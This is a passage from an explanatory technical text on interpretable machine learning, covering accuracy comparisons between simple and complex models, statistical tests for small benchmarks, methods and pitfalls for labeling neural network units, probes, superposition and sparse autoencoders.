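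Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 data sets with five learning methods, from logistic regression to random forests. They estimated the size of each Rashomon set by sampling decision trees seven levels deep, with a margin of five percentage points. Where the set was relatively large, all five methods had training results within about five points of each other, and they did about as well on new data.

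However, even the "large" sets contained only about one tree in 10³⁹. At that rate, the random-scatter argument would work only if there were more than 10³⁹ simple models, so it can't explain the result. The experiment is evidence of a correlation, which the second argument may explain. The five-point margin is also generous, since it would allow 500 extra mistakes in a screening programme for 10,000 people.

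*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several standard methods first. If they perform similarly, a simpler model with similar accuracy may well exist, and looking for one is worth the computing time.

### Comparisons on tables of data

Kadra and colleagues report enough detail to show where simple models perform about as well as complex ones. The table gives test AUROC after tuning for six of their data sets. CatBoost, the strongest black box in their study, builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

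| Data set | Cases | Single tree | Logistic regression | Linear model per case | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 690 | 0.905 | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.920 |
| Blood transfusion | 748 | 0.647 | 0.729 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.863 | 0.826 |
| Guillermo | 20,000 | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.868 | 0.912 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 0.903 | 0.907 | 0.933 | 0.939 |
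| Higgs | 98,050 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.817 | 0.808 |

On 16 of the 35 data sets, the better of the single tree and logistic regression came within 0.01 of CatBoost or beat it. On eight, it was more than 0.05 behind. The five smallest data sets, with 690 to 1,080 cases, are all among the 16. CatBoost led by more than 0.02 on 11 of the 15 data sets with more than 40,000 cases. Splitting error into approximation and estimation error predicts roughly this pattern.

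In one respect, these figures overstate the case for interpretable models. On eight of the 16 data sets, the simpler model with comparable accuracy was a logistic regression with more than 100 inputs, and one of these had more than 4,000. Lipton would not call such a model simulatable.

The same study also tested neural additive models, which use a small network to learn one curve per input and add the curves up. With default settings, they scored below logistic regression on 20 of 21 data sets. The training or the settings must have caused the low scores, not the additive form, because an additive model can copy any logistic regression by learning a straight line for each input. Kadra and colleagues write that they tuned every method, but the additive models have identical scores in the tuned and untuned tables, so they probably didn't tune this one.

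Their own method, the "linear model per case" in the table, uses a deep network to produce a separate weighted sum for each case. The network takes a patient's record and outputs a constant and a weight for each input. The prediction comes from multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results to the constant, so a doctor can see how much temperature or age contributed. On the 33 data sets where both methods ran, CatBoost scored higher on 20, lower on nine and the same on four. Its median lead was 0.003 and its largest was 0.044. A test of average ranks found no significant difference between the new method and either CatBoost or an ordinary network with the same design.

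The loss of accuracy is small partly because the format hardly restricts the model. The constant can also change from case to case, so the network could in principle put its whole answer in the constant and set every weight to zero. The doctor can follow the final sum but not the calculation that chose the weights. The weights also don't carry over well to other patients. In a toy problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points, the weights for one point correctly classified 84% of its ten nearest neighbours from each group, and 77% of its nearest 100.

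Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, used daily bicycle counts from four cities to look for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their models predicted the counts from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and temporary bike lanes. For each type of model they trained a small version, a large version and a tuned one. They then ranked all the models from most to least interpretable, first by type and then by number of parameters.

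Among the models classed as interpretable, the less interpretable ones predicted better, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Among the black boxes, the correlation was almost zero (−0.05), or 0.2 when counting only tuned models. Interpretable boosting models, which combine many small, readable effects into a prediction, did well and often beat the black boxes. For this problem, a user would lose accuracy by insisting on the simplest model but might lose none by choosing a more elaborate interpretable one. The ranking of model types by interpretability relies partly on judgement, and four cities with similar inputs are a narrow basis for a general claim.

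### Images, sound and text

Photographs, recordings and text are harder for simple models because the individual inputs mean little. The "age" column in a table means the same thing in every row, but a given pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, and moving the camera slightly changes every pixel. A short rule about pixels is therefore unlikely to recognize dogs. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but argues that designers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy. Obster and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to images, text or audio. Language models with very few nonzero weights are easier to analyse but less capable than ordinary models of the same size.

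Kadra and colleagues adapted their method to a 50-layer image classifier and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Over five runs, the adapted network averaged 87.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 88.8%. They call the 1.3-point difference statistically insignificant, but the adapted network could still be less accurate. If their error figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.1 points in favour of the adapted network to 3.6 points against it. The adapted network's explanation is also hard to use, because it gives a separate weight to each of the 3,072 numbers in an image.

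If the stronger model is a black box, a user can try to explain it afterwards, though whether this is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Rudin objects that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when. The explanation may also use different inputs from the model. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race. An explanation based on race could then match its outputs well, even though the model never uses race. For images, Rudin shows that a heat map of the regions a network relied on to call a picture a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for calling the same picture a flute.

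An imperfect explanation can still expose a serious fault. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She thinks that even an after-the-fact (post-hoc) explanation would have revealed this. Post-hoc explanations are reasonable for finding errors in a strong image model, but they are much weaker as a justification to a defendant or a patient, who needs to know what the model did in their own case.

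### Testing the difference on new data

Someone with their own data can directly measure how much accuracy they would lose by using a simpler model. They should first decide which models count as interpretable and how large a loss they would accept, because it is tempting to adjust both after seeing the results.

Both models need the same tuning effort. Obster and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for each type of model that had settings to tune, which is a sensible starting point. But an equal number of trials isn't enough if the range of settings is unsuitable. Kadra and colleagues limited each tree in their tuned forests to 26 end points, and these forests scored lower than the default ones on 25 of 35 data sets. The simple model also needs a good search method. Rudin warns that methods that build a tree one question at a time might use 200 conditions where five would be as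 accurate.

The two models should then be tested on the same held-out cases, which nobody has used for tuning. The split between training and test data should resemble the way the model will be used. Obster and colleagues assigned days to training or testing at random within each year, so a model could learn from the Monday and Wednesday around a Tuesday it had to predict. A city that wants to forecast next year's traffic should hold out the most recent year instead.

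Repeating the comparison with different random starts and data splits also shows how much the result depends on luck. But the runs reuse many of the same cases, so treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

The last step is to calculate an interval for the difference. Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect it. Let b be the number of test cases that only the complex model gets right, c the number that only the simple model gets right, and n the total. Then

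difference = (b − c) / n, with standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

and the 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the user decided beforehand to accept a loss of one point, the simple model passes only if the whole interval lies below one point. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small test can miss a large loss.

Jin and Sendhoff's breast cancer test set has 174 cases, so each case changes accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. A half-point gap in accuracy is smaller than the effect of one case, and much smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points for a single model near 96% accuracy.

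Comparing both models on the same cases helps, but not enough to settle which is more accurate. Suppose only the complex model is right on four cases, and only the simple model is right on two. The difference is 1.1 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.9 points. The data are consistent with the complex model being slightly worse or much better.

With so few disagreements, an exact test is more reliable than the formula. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each disagreement were a coin toss. That probability is 6.3% for a split of five to none and 3.1% for six to none, so at the usual 5% threshold the smallest detectable gap is six cases, or 3.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gap between models that disagree on 3% of cases, a user would need about 9,400 test cases, but the whole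 data set has only 699.

### What small benchmarks can show

A small data set can be enough to detect a large difference in accuracy. Jin and Sendhoff's network became four points more accurate when they added bare nuclei to cell size. That gain is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of cases, although they measured it on the training data.

Small data sets can't show that a simple model is as good as the best possible one. Suppose a simple model gets 168 of the 174 test cases right, or 96.6%. Another model would have to get all 174 right for the exact test to find a significant difference, so halving the number of errors would not be enough. When several methods reach about 96% on these data, they may be equally good, or the test set may be too small to separate them.

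More data of the same kind would solve that problem, but the benchmark would still measure how much accuracy a simpler model loses on only the easier part of the task. The doctor who scored the breast cancer cells had already turned a microscope image into nine meaningful numbers, so the network started from something close to symbols. A model that worked from the image would have to learn its own version of "uniformity of cell size", and anyone who wanted to understand the model would have to find out which hidden units, if any, represented that feature.

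## Giving a hidden unit a label and testing it

Engineers had to decide when to name a range of numbers long before anyone tried to name hidden units. Fuzzy rule systems contain rules such as "if the temperature is high, then test for influenza", where "high" has no sharp cut-off. Each such word stands for a fuzzy set, which gives every reading a degree of membership from 0 to 1. Jin and Sendhoff write that the sets for a measurement must be easy to tell apart before each can be given a meaningful term.

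The sets can lose this property when a computer adjusts them to reduce the error. In the table, "raised" and "high" start as separate ranges and end up covering almost the same readings.

| Membership at | 37.5 °C | 38.0 °C | 38.5 °C | 39.0 °C | 39.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Raised", before | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "High", before | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| "Raised", after | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
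| "High", after | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

One measure of similarity adds up the smaller of the two memberships at each reading and divides by the sum of the larger ones. The adjustment raises it from 0.125 (0.5/4) to 0.75 (3/4). The adjusted system may predict better, but a doctor could no longer explain how "raised" differs from "high". According to Jin and Sendhoff, researchers have dealt with this by minimizing the greatest similarity between any two sets, along with the error and the size of the rule set.

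Labeling a hidden unit requires more than distinct ranges, because researchers first have to find out whether its activation has anything to do with the proposed quantity, such as temperature. In a fuzzy system, the input is already known to be a temperature, and the only uncertainty is which temperatures each word covers.

### What a label can mean

A researcher who labels a unit "fever" may mean any of four things:

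- the unit responds to fever
- it responds to little else
- it affects the output as fever should
- someone who knows the label can predict the unit's activation on new inputs.

Evidence for one kind of claim about a hidden unit is often weak evidence for other kinds. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish descriptions of what activates a component from descriptions of what its activation causes, and prefer to have both. They treat every description as a hypothesis until someone tests it, and complain that researchers have often confused hypotheses with conclusions.

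Suppose a unit in an image network fires on 100 of 10,000 images, where "fires" means that its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Dogs appear in 400 of the images, including 80 of those 100. Three numbers describe how well the label "dog" fits:

- Precision is the share of firing images that show a dog, 80/100 = 0.80.
- Recall is the share of dog images on which the unit fires, 80/400 = 0.20.
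- Overlap is the number of images with both a dog and a firing unit, divided by the number with either, 80/420 = 0.19.

The precision is impressive given that dogs appear in only 4% of images. But the unit misses 320 of the 400 dogs, so it may respond only to one breed, or to dogs facing the camera. Someone who used the label to predict when the unit fires would be wrong about most dogs. None of the three numbers measures the unit's effect on the network's output.

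Several of the studies below use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires. In their terms, the label "dog" has a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.80. This section therefore describes their results in words.

### Writing labels by hand and by machine

The simplest way to find a label is to collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and look for what they have in common. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues automated this for image networks with Network Dissection. The method uses images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, and measures how much those pixels overlap with the ones where a unit's activation is high. It can only find concepts that someone has marked.

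Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, removed the need for a fixed list of concepts. GPT-4 read text excerpts together with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions p,

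r = Σ(a − mean of a)(p − mean of p) / √[Σ(a − mean of a)² × Σ(p − mean of p)²].

For example, if the activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. The prediction gets a high score even though it misses the weaker activation. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number would not change the score.

Predicting a unit's activation on every token takes a lot of computation. EleutherAI, a research group, developed methods that need less because they ask a language model for yes-or-no answers. In detection, the model is given the label and a passage, and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens fit the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes EleutherAI's system and the one by Bills and colleagues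 as the two that dominate current practice, and puts the saving from detection and open models at about 150-fold.

A label should fit neither too many inputs nor too few. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Every input that strongly activates the feature fits the broad label, so only other inputs can reveal that it is too broad.

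*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates a more careful procedure for a model that takes images and text. A language model describes a feature in one sentence, based on at most five of the examples that activate it most strongly. The procedure then tests the description on other examples that activate the feature and on random examples that should not. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the label "dog" gets 0.32. Random examples are an easy test, though, because a random image of a kitchen won't show whether a unit that responds to dogs also responds to wolves.

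### Scores that hide bad labels

A label can look excellent or poor depending on how we score it. Treating the label "dog" as a prediction of when the unit fires gives these results.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 0.39 |
| F1 | 0.32 |
| Overlap | 0.19 |

Accuracy is high because most images contain no dog and don't activate the unit. A label that applied to no image would have an even higher accuracy, 0.99. Balanced accuracy averages the share of images activating the unit that the label covers (80%) and the share of other images that it excludes (97%). The 320 dog images that don't activate the unit barely lower this average, because they are a small part of the 9,900 images on which the unit is inactive.

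*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores by making correct labels too narrow or too broad. One test randomly removes half of the inputs to which a label applies, and the other adds random inputs until the label applies to twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 images, and its label applies to exactly those 100. If we replace the label with a broader one that applies to those images and 100 others, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.5, but the accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%. The share of firing images that fit the label stays at 100%. Researchers commonly test a label by asking people whether it matches the unit's strongest examples. This test measures only that share, so it can't detect a label that is too broad.

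Only five scores passed both tests: correlation, F1, overlap, cosine similarity (a relative of correlation) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they work badly for rare concepts. Correlation passed only on a representative sample and failed when half the sample consisted of the strongest examples, as in the method of Bills and colleagues.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show how a wrong label can score well, using a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a label that reads "2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on five of the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. The strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake shows up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching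 the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared scores on units with a known meaning, such as the outputs of an image classifier. They measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is guessing. On this measure, correlation reached 0.88 with a representative sample and 0.66 with half strong and half random examples.

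Having people judge every input in a representative sample is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by choosing informative inputs more often and weighting the answers to compensate. In the dog example, a person could inspect all 100 firing images and 99 of the other 9,900, counting each of the 99 as 100 images. About three of them would show a dog, which suggests 300 missed dogs, close to the true 320. But the person could easily find two or five instead, which would give an estimated recall of 0.29 or 0.14. Choosing more of the images that an automatic labeler marks as likely to contain a dog helps reduce this error. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that importance sampling reduced the cost of human ratings about 30-fold.

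### Good scores without reading the label

The way researchers prepare test examples can also give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that collects labels and scores. The tests covered 500 randomly chosen features of a small version of GPT-2. Excerpts that activate a feature are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the language models that read the labels.

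Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. If the marks in the negative examples were in random places instead of where Chen put them, the rule would score 0.88, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be clear. But a rule that only counts the marks scored 0.97, and its score doesn't depend on where the marks in the negative examples are.

The language models may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. Chen also found that labels help on text without the position cue. On excerpts cut at random places, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations of 49 features when it was given the correct labels, and 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score that a rule can get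 on the same examples without the label. Testing with shuffled labels takes little compute and directly measures how much the label contributes.

### Labels that fit one data set

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with a date and described historical events, while those from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a label that was wrong for the other two.

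To see how common this is, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sets were random. Both found a pattern in

- 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron
- 82% of the sets that scored highest on a random combination of neurons
- 14% of the sets of random sentences.

The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four data sets. Random combinations produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern in a neuron is not evidence that the neuron has a special role.

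Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the patterns partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, so the ten that score highest in any direction are often close to one another and share a topic. The data sets also occupy different regions of activation space, so the topic of the highest-scoring sentences differs from one data set to another.

Some patterns carry over from one collection of text to another. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections. About 6% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in both, compared with the 3% or so we would expect if the trends in the two collections were unrelated.

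The remedy is to test a label on inputs that weren't used to write it, including some from a different source. A random split of one data set isn't enough, because the held-out Quora questions would also have supported the label about songs. Comparing the unit with random combinations of units shows whether the pattern is specific to that unit.

### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

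Huang and colleagues tested labels from Bills and colleagues for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. About 1,700 labels, the best 0.6%, had a correlation of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of these. For each label, another language model wrote sentences containing words that should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues also collected text that did activate the neuron and checked whether that text matched the label.

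The neurons fired on 64% of the words that matched their labels, but only 50% of the text that made them fire matched. The average F1 was 0.56. Labels assigned to random neurons scored 0, so the original labels contained information. But a neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a class on Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, and did not fire in one about shopping on Thursday.

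Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so even a very weak activation on text outside the label was an error. Some labels may therefore describe the strong activations correctly and fail only on weak ones. But the low threshold also made it easier for a neuron to count as firing on words that match its label, and the neurons still didn't fire on 36% of them.

Among these 300 labels, F1 had almost no correlation with the original score (−0.1). The sample included only scores from 0.8 to 1, which makes any relationship harder to see. Still, a user couldn't rely on small differences between high scores to pick the best labels.

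Negative examples would expose many of these errors, especially examples that closely resemble the concept. To test the label "Wednesday", a researcher should include Thursday and other words that often appear in timetables. The researcher also needs examples that activate the unit weakly or moderately, since the strongest activations alone can't show where the label stops fitting.

Vague wording makes such tests harder. More than 30% of the labels contain "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. People could make different predictions from the same label. A researcher can avoid this by listing a few inputs that should activate the unit and a few that should not before looking at the results. Huang and colleagues suggest that labels might be better written in a programming language than in English.

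### Changing the activation

A unit can respond reliably to a concept without affecting the network's output. An interchange intervention tests for an effect by running the network on one input while replacing the unit's activation with its value from another input. In the temperature network from the first section, the unit's activation is about −0.62 for the patient at 37.2 °C and 0.55 for the patient at 38.6 °C. Inserting the second activation into the first patient's calculation raises the output from 0.19 to 0.77, as expected if the label "fever" is correct.

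Huang and colleagues tested language models with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran tests like this on numbers, verbs, times and places, replacing the activations of groups of neurons with similar labels.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had no more effect than random neurons, though neurons about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept in the test inputs had a much larger effect on every task. This suggests that inaccurate labels were at least part of the problem.

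Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect. Some of the labels may still be right, because several neurons may carry the same information. Suppose the temperature network had two identical hidden units, each with half the original output weight. Replacing the activation of only one would raise the output for the cooler patient from 0.19 to 0.48, still below the threshold of 0.5. The answer would stay "no fever" even though the label "fever" fits both units. Changing both at once would show their effect.

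Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that intervening on combinations of neurons can produce "interpretability illusions". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that their definition of an illusion would also reject intuitive, desirable explanations, and attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Changing an existing unit avoids the search for a combination that works. Researchers still need to compare the effect with that of changing random units, because a large enough change to almost any part of a network can alter the output.

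### Labels in untrained networks

If labels describe what a network has learned, labels for a network with random weights should be worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They labeled features from sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. Fuzzing scores were often similar for trained and random models, though the difference was larger for the smallest models.

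The scores did fall close to chance in a more drastic control, where every occurrence of a word entered the model as new random numbers, so no feature could respond consistently to that word. With random weights, each word still enters as the same numbers every time, so a feature can fire whenever the word "papers" appears even if the model has learned nothing about papers. A label that mentions the word will then score well.

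Such a label may correctly describe what the feature responds to without showing that the network learned the concept or uses it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models the features stayed concentrated on a few words. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different words and still had accurate labels.

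In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but kept part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. Labels scored 0.87 in this setup, against 0.90 when the whole autoencoder was trained. A score of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder found the model's own concepts. The labels can still be correct, because the other parts of the autoencoder could adapt.

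Both results support running the same labeling procedure on a version of the network with random weights and reporting the difference. This is the right comparison for a claim about what the network learned, but a claim about what one unit responds to can also be true in a random network.

### Probes that compute the concept themselves

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for it in a network. A probe is a small model trained to predict the concept from the network's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to find many kinds of information in language models. They also note that the presence of information in a model doesn't by itself justify conclusions about whether or how the model uses it.

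The more flexible a probe is, the less its success reveals about the network. In the previous section's example, people have the disease if they have either a fever or a cough but not both. Suppose one hidden unit copies "fever" and another copies "cough". A probe that only computes a weighted sum of these units can't classify every patient correctly. A probe with its own hidden units can, but only because the probe itself, rather than the network, computes who has the disease from the two symptoms.

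In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained maps that match a network's activations to the variables in a proposed algorithm, and tested the match with interchange interventions. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, some map will match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task and that no layer loses information about the input.

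In practice, the maps worked even on networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. In language models with random weights, interventions using a flexible map had the predicted effect 100% of the time. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of number lists, they had the predicted effect more than 80% of the time in a small random network.

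The map for the language task failed on test sentences with names that were absent from training. It had apparently memorized details of the training names instead of learning a general variable for their order. Testing on new names is therefore a better check than testing on new sentences with the same names.

Simple maps were also more informative. A linear map, which only forms weighted sums, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and how closely it matched roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. But a linear map can miss information that a network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled limit on how complex a map should be.

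To manage this trade-off, researchers have proposed measuring how well the probe memorizes arbitrary answers, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring its description length. The plot resembles the Pareto front of networks, but it compares probes. If a very simple probe finds a concept, the network probably did most of the computation needed to identify it. If only a complex probe finds it, the researcher should check whether that probe performs equally well on a network with random weights.

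### A minimum standard of evidence

The table combines the remedies from these studies, none of which sets out a complete standard for labels. It has one row for each thing a label can mean.

| Claim | Minimum test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to the concept | Recall on new inputs from at least two sources | Random combinations of units |
| It responds to little else | Precision on inputs from the whole range of activations, and on near misses | How common the concept is overall |
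| It affects the output as the concept should | Interventions with a predicted result | Random units, and units chosen by activation alone |
| People can predict its activation from the label | Correlation or overlap on a representative sample | Shuffled labels, and rules that ignore the label |

The researcher should set the wording of the label and the threshold for "firing" before the test. To claim that the network learned the concept, the researcher should also compare it with the same network with random weights. If a probe found the concept, the researcher should report the probe's complexity and its accuracy on new kinds of input. If a language model makes the predictions in the last row, some people should make them too, because a description that works for GPT-4 might not work for a doctor.

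The tests a label needs depend on how it will be used. Precision may be enough for someone who wants to find a few pictures of dogs, but someone who plans to change the network's behaviour needs the interventions. No single cut-off for precision, recall or overlap suits all these uses. The dog unit's recall of 0.20 is too low to support the label "dog". A researcher could compare the 80 dogs that activate the unit with the 320 that do not, and propose a narrower label such as "dog facing the camera". The researcher would then need to test the new label on new images, because the old ones were used to choose it.

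For the smallest networks, the weights can replace most of this sampling. The hidden unit in the four-connection breast cancer network has uniformity of cell size as its only input, so the label "cell size" follows from its connections. The unit in the five-connection network also has bare nuclei as an input, and the network classifies a case as malignant if 14x₂ + 8.55x₆ is above 6.45, where x₂ is the cell size score and x₆ the bare nuclei score, each divided by 10. A sample with a normal cell size score of 1 and a bare nuclei score of 6 gives 14(0.1) + 8.55(0.6) = 6.53, just above the cut-off. "Abnormal cell size" would therefore be the wrong label for this unit, even though most of the cases that activate it strongly probably have abnormal cell sizes.

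## What to label when one unit carries several meanings

The hidden unit in the five-connection breast cancer network combines two measurements, but both describe abnormal cells, so a doctor could reasonably label it "cell abnormality". Other units are harder to name. One in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Someone who finds such a unit can list its meanings, separate its activations into groups, or label something other than the unit.

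### Three symptoms in two units

Suppose a network stores whether a patient has a fever, a cough or a rash, but has only two hidden units for the purpose. Each symptom can have its own direction, meaning a fixed pair of activations:

| Symptom | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1 | 0 |
| Cough | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rash | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. If a patient has several symptoms, the symptoms' activations add up. To read a symptom back, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that symptom's pair, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. This recovers any single symptom exactly. For example, a patient with only a fever produces activations of 1 and 0, which give a reading of 1 for fever and −0.5 for both cough and rash, and the negative readings become 0.

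When two symptoms occur together, each lowers the other's reading. Fever and cough at full strength produce activations of 0.5 and 0.87, which give a reading of 0.5 for each symptom instead of 1. A later unit that responds only to readings above 0.75 wouldn't respond to either. If the fever is mild, with a strength of 0.5, and the cough is at full strength, the activations are 0 and 0.87 and the reading for fever is 0. All three symptoms at full strength cancel out, so the network produces the same activations for a patient with all of them as for a healthy patient.

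How much this matters depends on how often symptoms coincide. If each one independently affects 5% of patients, only 0.7% have two or more, but if each affects half of patients, half have two or more. Storing more concepts than there are units therefore does little harm as long as the concepts are rare.

This arrangement is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes it as a way for a network to simulate a larger one. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with five concepts in two neurons, and describes a small network that Anthropic trained to remember 400 features with 30 neurons.

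Neither unit in the three-symptom network can be labeled with a single symptom, because unit 1 responds to all three and unit 2 responds to cough and rash with opposite signs. It helps to label positive and negative activations separately. A positive activation of unit 1 then indicates fever, a positive activation of unit 2 indicates cough, and a negative activation of unit 2 indicates rash. Only the negative half of unit 1 remains ambiguous. However, two units have only four halves, so five concepts couldn't each have a separate half.

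A representation can also be distributed, meaning spread over several units, without superposition. Suppose fever is stored as (0.71, 0.71) and cough as (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both symptoms, but the directions are perpendicular, so the symptoms don't interfere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways units can be polysemantic without superposition. The others are features that don't correspond to straight directions, and combinations that have no separate features. A polysemantic unit is therefore not enough to show that the network stores more concepts than it has units.

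Whether the directions that represent concepts line up with single units depends partly on the network's design. If a layer applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU to each unit separately, it treats single units differently from mixtures of units, which makes concepts more likely to line up with single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes such a layer as having a privileged basis and suggests that superposition works against this alignment.

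### Learning features from activations

If the units don't have names, a researcher can look for the directions and label those. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns these directions from a large collection of the network's activations. Its encoder turns a set of activations x into features f, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the features:

f = g(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Df + b.

Here g is usually the ReLU, W and D are tables of weights, and b and c are biases. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. An SAE usually has many more features than there are units, but only a few should be active for any one input. In the basic version, training minimises

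Σ(x − x̂)² + λ Σf.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activation of the features. Training also has to keep the directions at a fixed length, since it could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

For the three-symptom network, an ideal SAE would have three features with the directions in the table above. A researcher could then label them "fever", "cough" and "rash".

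The objective has the same form as the weighted score E + λΩ for training simple networks and involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a larger network has perpendicular directions for fever, cough, rash and recent travel, and one patient's activations contain them at strengths of 3, 1, 0.4 and 0.1. The table shows the features that minimise the objective for this patient. The last column gives the squared error as a share of the total squared strength.

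| λ | Fever | Cough | Rash | Travel | Active features | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33.6% |

A larger penalty leaves fewer features to read, but those features are weaker and reproduce the activations less exactly. Some designs avoid the weakening by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features at full strength. Keeping only fever and cough, at their full strengths of 3 and 1, would lose 1.7% instead of 6.6%.

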